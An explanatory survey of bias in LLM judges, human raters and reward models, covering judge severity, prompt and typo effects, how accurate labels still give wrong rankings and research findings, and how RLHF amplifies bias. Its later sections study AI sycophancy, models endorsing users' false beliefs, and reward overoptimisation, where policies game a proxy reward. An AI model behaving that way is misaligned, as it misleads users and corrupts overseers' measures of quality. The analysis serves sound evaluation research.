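*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 AI judges on 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, but every judge's marks correlated about equally well with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation does not change when a judge takes 200 points off every essay, so a team that chose its judge by correlation alone would not notice the difference.

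On a second set of essays, in English, the spread in the AI judges' severity covered 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of a large panel with two people exaggerates the contrast. But on a measure that accounts for this, the AI judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

Severity also changed with all five model updates or replacements that Sunkavalli tested, by up to 133 points. If a school switched models between two year groups, its average mark could fall by that much even if the students wrote equally well. Averaging repeated marks from the same judge made them more stable but no more accurate. The panel included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, so recent models have this problem too.

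### Estimating several biases at once

These biases can occur together in one verdict. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, tried to separate them by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a chance of winning:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma + \lambda_A - \lambda_B)}}$$

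Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the abilities of the two models, $\gamma$ is the advantage of appearing first, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the judge's preferences for each model's family. Katoch and colleagues also included response length and a severity term for marks given to single answers. They fitted the statistical model jointly to GPT-4's comparisons and single-answer marks on MT-Bench.

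The length estimate was 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. Between two equally able models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 54% of the time. The same-family estimate was 0.411, which would raise the chance of winning an even match to 60%. The position estimate was −0.165, which would give the first answer a 46% chance, but the published interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero. The table of results has no estimate for severity.

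The same-family figure also calls for caution. If GPT-4 supplies all the verdicts, the data alone cannot distinguish a preference for OpenAI's models from those models being better. Awuni and colleagues avoided this by having every model family judge every pair.

The joint model shows how a bias can affect a ranking. In the MT-Bench data, Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while the weaker LLaMA-13B mostly appeared first. Any preference for one position would therefore have helped one model and hurt the other. Correcting for bias changed the order of about one in ten pairs of models. But the estimates describe an old judge, since the verdicts came from the 2023 version of GPT-4.

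### Bias from the prompt

Developers often include a few graded examples in a judge's prompt to show what they want. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the verdicts in those examples affect the grading. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, decided whether a model's answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. Its prompt contained four examples, and the number with the verdict "yes" varied from one to three.

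With three "yes" examples, measured accuracy on the NExT-QA benchmark was 82.2%, which is 26.8 points above the average for the other prompts. On MSVD-QA, the increase was 15.6 points. Three "no" examples caused no matching drop.

The extra accuracy was not real. Ahmad and colleagues checked 200 NExT-QA answers that were identical under every prompt, and people accepted 56.5% of them. The judge accepted 58% when its examples were mostly "no" and 86% when they were mostly "yes". If the human verdicts are taken as the truth, the switch to mostly "yes" examples raised the judge's sensitivity from 0.73 to 0.94 but lowered its specificity from 0.62 to 0.24. The 58% was close to the human rate only because 33 wrong acceptances nearly cancelled out 30 wrong rejections.

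Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already favoured "yes", as other AI judges have been reported to do, so "yes" examples strengthened an existing bias while "no" examples first had to overcome it. They did not test this explanation directly. The evidence for the asymmetry comes from one set of mostly "yes" examples and one set of mostly "no" examples, and the "yes" set contained a different mix of question types. The judge is a small model from 2024, so the effect may differ in size in newer models.

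Leaving information out of the prompt can do as much damage. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges look for errors in text written from a source. Each judge's average of sensitivity and specificity was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so Youden's J rose from about 0.15 to about 0.57.

### Typing errors that become bias

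Random errors in the text a judge reads can produce systematic errors in its verdicts. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, using 3,822 model-written replies to questions that invite a stereotype. One question is which of two employees on a double shift lacked stamina, although the text gives no firm basis for choosing. A judge decided whether each reply pointed to one person, which Ryu and colleagues count as biased, or to neither, which they count as neutral.

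They then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and asked again. If the errors only made the judge less certain, verdicts might change about equally in both directions. In the weaker judges they did not:

| Judge | Release | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 30 | 24 |
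| Gemma-4-12B | June 2026 | 31 | 9 |

The problem is serious in some small models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the net change of 238 verdicts raises the measured share of biased replies from about 45% to 51%. For GPT-5.4, the strongest judge in the test, the change is less than 0.2 percentage points, and the difference between the two directions could be due to chance.

Ryu and colleagues hypothesise that a judge can find bias in a surviving fragment of a reply but needs the whole reply to rule bias out. Their experiment measures whether verdicts change, not whether they are correct, and nobody checked that people would read the damaged replies the same way as the originals. Where the effect occurs, it could distort comparisons between groups of users. If one group makes more typing errors than another, a judge like Llama-3.1-8B would find more bias in that group's text even if the content were the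 same.

### Human raters

People also prefer answers for reasons other than quality, such as agreement with the user's views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of existing human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. An answer can be right to agree with the user, so this preference causes a labelling error only when it leads raters to choose a worse answer.

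Evidence that human raters favour length is less direct. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites work in which reward models gave higher scores to longer answers even when the extra text did not help. Those scores could reflect the raters' preferences or a shortcut the models learned in training. The paper also describes a correction that removes the effect of length from an AI judge's verdicts and brings the resulting ranking closer to that of human voters on Chatbot Arena. This suggests that the voters rewarded length less than the AI judge did, but not that they ignored it.

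A rater's judgment may also change with fatigue, stress or working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain could come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. Their paper is an audit framework with a hypothesis, predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of strain or fatigue in people who compare AI answers. Its evidence comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where researchers and journalists have documented repeated exposure to disturbing material, heavy workloads and little mental health support. This evidence makes the idea plausible, but it does not show that strain changed anyone's preference labels.

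The paper also gives a formula for the size of such a bias. If a share $f$ of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by $\delta$, the overall preference for that kind of answer rises by $f\delta$. In a hypothetical case where 20% of labels are affected and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, the shift is three percentage points, however many raters there are.

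Testing the idea requires records of who gave each label, when, and what they had read beforehand. If strain affects ratings, a rater's preferences should drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, even after accounting for changes in topics and grading instructions. Public datasets often include times but rarely identify raters reliably or record their earlier tasks, so the companies that collect the labels are best placed to check.

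## Why accurate labels can still give wrong rankings and findings

Developers often justify using an AI judge by citing its agreement rate, the share of items on which its verdict matches the trusted label. This rate measures how often the judge is wrong, but not whether its mistakes make a score too high or too low, or which items they fall on. A judge that is usually right can therefore rank two models in the wrong order, and labels that are 94% accurate can give a researcher a worse estimate than labels that are 85% accurate.

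### What an agreement rate leaves open

Dorner and colleagues express the bias of a judge's score through the model's true score $b$, the judge's sensitivity $p$ and its specificity $q$:

$$\text{judge bias} = (1 - q)(1 - b) - (1 - p)\,b$$

The first term is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and the second is the share it wrongly rejects. Bias is the first share minus the second, while the agreement rate, $r$, is one minus their sum. On the 1,000 answers in the first section, the example judge wrongly accepted 12% and wrongly rejected 6%, so its agreement was 82% and its bias was +6 points.

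With the same 82% agreement, the bias would be +18 points if all of those mistakes were wrong acceptances and −18 if all were wrong rejections. In general, a judge with agreement $r$ can have a bias of up to $1 - r$ in either direction, provided the model gives enough incorrect answers for the judge to accept or enough correct ones for it to reject.

The biases for two models can also point in opposite directions. Suppose two models have true scores of 75% and 85%, and a judge has 90% agreement on each. The judge could score the weaker model at 85% and the stronger one at 75%. Without further assumptions, a team can safely rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1 - r)$, which is 20 points here. The best models are often only a few points apart. To safely rank models two points apart, the team would need a judge with more than 99% agreement on each.

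Norman and colleagues measured agreement rates in spring 2026 that show what this rule means for actual judges. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can spot the objectively correct answer, for example in mathematics or coding, and RewardBench consists of answer pairs, one preferred and one rejected.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement | Gap needed | Llama 3.3 70B's agreement | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
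| MT-Bench | 84.9% | 30 points | 84.1% | 32 points |
| JudgeBench | 96.4% | 7 points | 66.4% | 67 points |
| RewardBench | 95.6% | 9 points | 89.2% | 22 points |

The two judges look almost equally good on MT-Bench but are 30 points apart on JudgeBench, so an agreement rate from one task may not hold for another. The rates are also averages over answers from many models, but applying the rule requires a separate rate for each model in the ranking.

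Human-written answer keys have the same problem. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) cites a 2021 audit by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, who found that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, enough to change which models ranked highest. By the rule above, a key with 3.3% errors is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 6.6 points apart.

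### How a judge can reverse a ranking

The rule describes the worst case, but Dorner and colleagues show that a simple case can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the answer key is the judge's own answers, which are right 80% of the time. Two newer models are strictly better than the judge, meaning they get right every question the judge does and some others too.

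| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% | 95% |
| Judge and model both right | 80% | 80% |
| Judge and model both wrong | 15% | 5% |
| Score from the judge | 95% | 85% |

With only two possible answers, a judge and a model that are both wrong have given the same answer, so the judge marks the model's mistake as correct. When the model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the correct answer as a mistake. The model's score equals the judge's accuracy plus the model's error rate, so the score falls as the model improves, and a perfect model would get 80%. The judge's verdicts are correct 80% of the time for both models, but the resulting score is 10 points too high for one model and 10 points too low for the other.

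Real models are rarely strictly better than a judge, although Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that this is roughly true of many image and text classifiers. Having more than two possible answers also weakens the effect, because a judge and a model can then give different wrong answers.

To see how much of the problem remains, they tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. In one test, they used answers from GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, to grade Claude Sonnet and several invented models, which they made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. This badly distorted the ranking. In a more realistic test, Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, graded the ten models that led a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. The ranking changed a great deal but was not fully reversed. Both judges are now old, and a stronger judge would make fewer of the same errors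 as the models it grades. But the same problem can recur whenever a new model is better than the judge.

Low agreement does not always spoil a ranking. Dorner and colleagues also tried a judge that gave the right answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, and the MMLU ranking stayed almost intact. With four options, such a judge would score an 85% model at about 53% and a 95% model at about 58%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still scores higher because the judge's errors don't depend on which model it is grading.

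### Close and distant competitors

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested much newer judges on customer-service agents, which are models that handle tasks such as changing a flight. It ranked 25 agents, made by running 14 models from six providers at up to two settings each. Another model played the customer, and a judge scored the conversations. The reference was a mostly automatic check of whether the agent had completed the task, for example by making the right change in a database.

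Claude Opus 4.8's ranking of all 25 agents closely matched the reference, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, Opus 4.8 ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with 0.9% for pairs further apart. GPT-5.5 did so in 39% of the close pairs. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so these judges added only modest information about close pairs.

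The 31% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 50%. Some of the disagreement may also come from the reference, since each agent's success rate is estimated from a limited number of tasks. The difference between close and distant pairs still matters in practice, because more than half of the pairs in the top half of the ranking were close, and a developer choosing between two good versions of an agent will usually face such a pair.

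The same experiment included a judge instructed to rate only how satisfied the customer would be. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with those of three human raters on 150 conversations. But the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that the people rated as satisfying, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample. The judge's high agreement with people was of no use for measuring task success, because the people were rating satisfaction.

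Trusted labels for each model can remove the bias from its score. But Dorner and colleagues show that a judge less accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half.

### How accurate labels distort research findings

Researchers who use AI labels as data face a similar problem when they compare groups. *Benchmark Illusion* simulates the drug-safety study mentioned earlier, with 10,000 patients and a new drug that multiplies the odds of an adverse event by 2.7. Three imaginary labellers read the records:

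| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | × 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of events on the new drug, 1% on the old | 93.6% | × 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of events on the new drug, 30% on the old | 93.8% | × 4.2 |

The random errors shrink the estimated effect, as expected. The second labeller shrinks it further despite being much more accurate, because most of its errors are missed events in one group. The third has almost the same accuracy as the second but makes the drug look far more harmful than it is.

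Yang and Wang, who wrote the paper, then had eight open-weight models relabel the texts from two published studies. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils in the United States. The programme's effect size was 0.44 with the original human scores for the pupils' essays, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. The effect closest to the original came from Gemma-3-27B, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, compared with 0.73 for the best model.

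The second study tested whether Russian state television mentions the country's officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Human labels indicated that it does, but labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. This task leaves more room for interpretation because the labeller must decide whether a report credits or blames officials, and the crowdworkers who supplied the human labels could also be wrong. Even so, the models led to opposite conclusions from the same broadcasts, so they cannot all be right.

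*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that models err in different directions on socially sensitive texts. A lenient model can make an online community look safer than it is, and a model that favours neutral labels can make public opinion look less polarised. Switching models partway through a project could therefore create a false trend, like the shifts in essay marks described earlier.

### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

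Suppose a researcher uses AI labels to find out whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain a larger share of right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The conclusion can be wrong in four ways:

- A false positive, or Type I error: the AI labels show a significant difference where trusted labels would show none.
- A false negative, or Type II error: the AI labels miss a difference that trusted labels would show.
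- A wrong sign, or Type S error: the AI labels show a significant difference in the opposite direction.
- A wrong size, or Type M error: the direction is right, but the difference is too large or too small.

If a labeller with a positive J has the same error rates in both groups, its errors only shrink the measured difference between the groups, which leads to false negatives and underestimates. Apart from chance, it produces false positives and wrong signs only if its error rates differ between the groups.

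In 2025, researchers measured how often all four happen and named the problem "LLM hacking". They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, on subjects such as hate speech, misinformation and party manifestos. Eighteen models labelled the texts, using several prompts each, and produced 13 million labels in total. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as texts by men and texts by women. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and the AI labels and compared the conclusions.

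| Source of labels | False positives | False negatives | Wrong signs | Overall risk | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% | 77% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% | – |

The false positive rate covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and the next two columns cover those where the labels did show one. The overall risk gives the two groups equal weight, so the best models reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time on a balanced set of hypotheses. The last column covers only findings that got the direction right.

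Random labels miss nearly every real difference between groups, but they seldom produce a false one, because they are assigned the same way in both groups. GPT-4o's labels produced false differences three times as often, which suggests that many of its errors depended on features of the texts that also differed between the groups. High accuracy did not rule out such errors. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still had a 50% risk of leading to a wrong conclusion.

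The 31% may overstate the problem, because a conclusion counted as wrong whenever it differed from the one drawn from human labels, even where the evidence was borderline. Among the wrong conclusions, the estimates from human and AI labels were statistically distinguishable in only 58% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. In some of the remaining cases, the two estimates may have been similar but on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

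A dishonest researcher could push the rate far above 31% by trying several combinations of model and prompt and reporting only one that gives a significant result. For 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, at least one combination produced such a result.

### Human labels as protection

The researchers also tested ways to reduce these risks with a limited number of human labels. A random sample of 100 human labels, analysed alone, gave fewer false positives than datasets of up to 10,000 texts labelled by AI. In this comparison, uncorrected AI labels produced false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no difference, and mixing in some human labels did not solve the problem.

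An analysis with only 100 labels misses many real differences. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than for any method that used AI labels. When only a few human labels were available, adding labels from a strong model could reduce the overall risk.

Two statistical corrections, which use the human labels to adjust the regression, greatly reduced false positives. One of them brought the false positive rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the false negative rate by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and AI labels, and a corrected comparison can still point in the wrong direction. Other precautions helped less. Using human labels to choose the best model for each task, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the overall risk by about four points. Strong agreement among the human labellers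 did not predict a lower risk.

### Larger effects and newer models

When the human labels gave a result just short of significance, the AI labels turned it into a false positive close to 70% of the time. The risk was lower further from the threshold, though it did not disappear. Larger effects are safer, but a very small p-value from AI labels is still weaker evidence than it looks, because even a modest bias can produce one in a large dataset.

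The strongest model in that study, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested 20 newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.8, on two tasks that they knew had no effect to find. In the first, the models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so every "AI" label was presumably wrong.

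The five newest models, released from April 2026 onwards, labelled at most about 2% of the reviews as AI-written under any of the 11 prompts and settings that gave usable results. Some slightly older models did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes when it read the reviews one at a time, but it labelled 11% to 13% of them as AI-written when given ten at once. A researcher who used only the second method could have reported that more than a tenth of the reviews from 2020 were AI-written.

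In the second task, the models read what 100 people had eaten on two consecutive days and decided which day had fewer calories. The second day actually had fewer calories for 49% of the people. Opus 4.8 put this share between 44% and 51%, depending on the setting, and GPT-5.5 put it between 50% and 57%. Only two settings, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59%, the share at which a standard test on 100 people would report an effect.

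These results suggest that newer models produce fewer false findings about a simple rate. They are weaker evidence about comparisons between groups of texts, which Thomas and colleagues did not test.

They also propose a safeguard against choosing a model and prompt for the result it gives. Researchers would publish their full procedure, then run it on the next suitable model released, which they could not have tried beforehand. In the diet task, 32 of 44 false effects disappeared when the analysis was rerun on the next model. Some probably disappeared by chance, since the study counted anything at or above 53% as a false effect. The other 12 reappeared, so waiting for a new model does not protect against errors that successive models share.

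## How reward models learn and amplify bias in preference labels

Wrong labels used in training change how a model behaves, whereas in an evaluation they only make the result wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns a consistent bias from the raters' choices. The policy then learns that bias from the reward model and can amplify it.

### How choices become scores

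The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a chance of being preferred, also works in reverse. If a share $p$ of raters prefer A, the gap that fits their choices is

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even split gives a gap of 0, a 62% share gives a gap of 0.5, and a 73% share gives a gap of 1.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to train a reward model on raters' choices between two answers. For each comparison, the model assigns a probability to the answer the rater chose, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If 73 of 100 raters chose A over B, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Raters seldom judge the same pair 100 times, so the model pools evidence from many pairs and learns how much raters value features that recur across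 answers.

Disagreement between raters is therefore useful, because it shows how close two answers are. Careless mistakes bring the scores closer together but keep them in order. Suppose raters press the wrong button 20% of the time, regardless of the answers. An answer that 73% of them prefer then gets 64% of the recorded votes, and the gap between the learned scores shrinks from 1 to 0.57.

### Which biases cancel

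Suppose a user states a false belief, and one answer corrects it while another agrees with it. The correct answer is better by 0.5, but raters add 1.0 to any answer that agrees with the user. The reward model is trained only on the raters' choices, so it learns a gap of 0.5 − 1.0, or −0.5. The correct answer wins 38% of comparisons, when it would have won 62% without the bonus. Collecting more of these labels would make the estimated gap more precise, but it would still be negative.

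If raters had added 1.0 to both answers, the bonus would have cancelled, just as a judge's severity does in a comparison. A bonus tied to a feature cancels only when both answers have that feature. In the example, all the damage comes from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other does not.

A bias can affect the reward model even if only some raters have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a reward model trained on a mixture of raters fits their average rate of preference. Suppose half the raters add the bonus and prefer the correct answer in 38% of comparisons, while the other half do not add it and prefer the correct answer in 62%. The average is 50%, so the reward model learns no preference for the correct answer.

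Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well reward models tolerate label errors that favour no feature. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a collection of comparisons labelled from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). In some runs they moved labels one level up or down with equal chance, and in others they replaced labels with random ones. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%.

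| Share of labels changed | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable harm. Replacing labels at random lowered accuracy, but it was still 75.7% when half the labels had been replaced. The scores in the middle column do not fall steadily, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

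Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level moves "systematic shift noise", but their test is too narrow to support their conclusion that their method absorbs systematic biases. The moves were equally likely in both directions, and a single step can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. A test of systematic error in the sense used here would have moved labels towards answers with a particular feature, such as agreement with the user. The results fit the arithmetic above for errors unrelated to the content, but they do not show that reward models resist a bias tied to a feature.

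### How noisy preference datasets are

Estimates of the error rate in public preference data vary enormously. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give figures for five datasets:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Number of samples | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
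| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The flags come from Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels at odds with a model's predictions. Nobody rechecked the labels by hand for these figures, so a flag can mean that the label is wrong, that the model is wrong, or that reasonable people disagree about the answers. It seems more likely that the model could not predict many of the raters' choices than that SHP's labels are barely better than coin flips, which is what the last figure would imply if every flag meant a wrong label.

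The method also misses the errors that matter most in training. If raters consistently reward agreement, a model can learn that pattern, and the biased labels will match its predictions. A strongly biased dataset could therefore have a very low estimated noise rate.

### How training amplifies a bias

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training against a reward model increases this tendency. Their result also applies to any other behaviour that can be scored for each answer.

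Training usually balances two aims. The policy should earn a high reward, but it should also stay close to the starting model, so that it does not lose its other abilities. The standard measure of the distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy gives every answer the same probability as the starting model did. Shapira and colleagues write the balance as

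$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{\beta} \times \text{KL divergence}$$

where $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. A larger $\beta$ makes distance cheaper and lets the policy chase reward harder. The best possible policy under this rule has a simple form. It takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

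Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. After training, the average of $g$ equals the starting model's average of $g \times e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$, its average of $e^{\beta r}$. Subtracting the original average of $g$ leaves

$$\text{change in the behaviour} = \frac{\text{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ is always positive, training increases a behaviour exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$ tend to be high together across the starting model's answers.

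Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and, as in the earlier example, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. At a pressure of 1, training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, so the rate of agreement rises to 0.3 × 1.65 / (0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7), or 41%. At a pressure of 4, the multiplier is $e^{2}$, or 7.39, and the rate rises to 76%.

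The policy can therefore become more biased than the raters, who chose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. If the starting model agreed half the time, an optimisation pressure of 1 would reproduce the raters' 62%, but a pressure of 4 would give 88%. In both cases the reward model has copied the bias accurately, and the extra agreement comes from the optimisation.

The effect also depends on the starting model. Training can only reweight answers that the starting model might give, so it has less to amplify if that model almost never endorses a false belief. If the model endorsed the belief 1% of the time, a pressure of 4 would raise the rate to about 7%. That is a sevenfold increase, but a much smaller rise in percentage points than from 30% to 76%.

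### When the average reward misleads

At low pressure, the direction of the change depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward. At high pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the direction, because the exponential gives them so much weight.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case where training first raises agreement with the user, then lowers it as the pressure increases. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose half of a starting model's answers agree with the user and all of those score 1. Of the correcting answers, 90% score 0 and 10% score 2, for an average of 0.2. At a pressure of 1, agreement rises from 50% to 62%, as the averages suggest. At a pressure of 3, it falls to 33%, because the few corrections that score 2 now outweigh the agreeing answers. The reverse could also happen if a few very highly rated flattering answers outweighed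 many decent corrections. A short training run may therefore be a poor guide to a longer one.

Counting how often raters prefer agreement can also mislead, because the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, not on the share of comparisons won. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of the corrections. An auditor would need to look at how lopsided the wins and losses are, as well as how many there are.

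These results assume unlimited preference data and a training method that reaches the best policy exactly. The link from labels to rewards also assumes that the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues show that when the choices do not fit it, the average log-odds can favour agreement while the fitted rewards favour correction, although a large enough bias still carries over into the rewards.

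### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that stuck to the facts. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128 answers.

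On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones. The proportion was similar for three reward models of different designs, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The correcting answers scored higher on the remaining prompts, so these reward models did not generally score agreement higher.

The second experiment tested whether the reward gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. It used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The gap was measured on answers written by a different model, which makes the prediction more convincing. The policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before,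 but that comparison involved only one pair of models.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Shapira and colleagues asked for support in one set of answers and accuracy in the other, and did not control for length or emotional tone, so some of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for encouraging prose. Their reward models are also smaller than many that companies use.

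As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example the right penalty is 0.5, which removes the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement during training. The detector will make errors, which the policy may learn to exploit.

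### Overoptimisation

A reward model can mislead a policy even if the labels contain no mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels and optimised policies against them. Since the gold model defined true quality, they could track both the gold and proxy scores throughout.

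The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

$$\text{best-of-}n: \; d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}: \; d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and further optimisation makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

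Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything. Training a proxy on four times as many comparisons improved the final gold score, but training it four times on the same comparisons did not.

Simple noise in the reward would not cause the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so the true score still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must come from noise with a different distribution or from some other flaw in the proxy, such as a feature that correlates with quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones.

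Their set-up also leaves out the raters' own biases, because the gold model is right by definition. If real raters reward agreement, a reward model that matched them perfectly would still push a policy towards sycophancy while the "gold" score kept rising.

### What later work has found

Later studies found the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. Direct alignment methods train the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits its results, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

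*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports overoptimisation with rubric-based rewards. In a run on medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy score had climbed to 72%, but the gold score had fallen below its peak. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

But a flawed reward does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality could also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on how the reward's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. An error that adds the same amount to every answer is harmless because it cancels when answers are compared.

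Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, the policy has not used all the information in the labels. If $\log M$ is smaller, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation.

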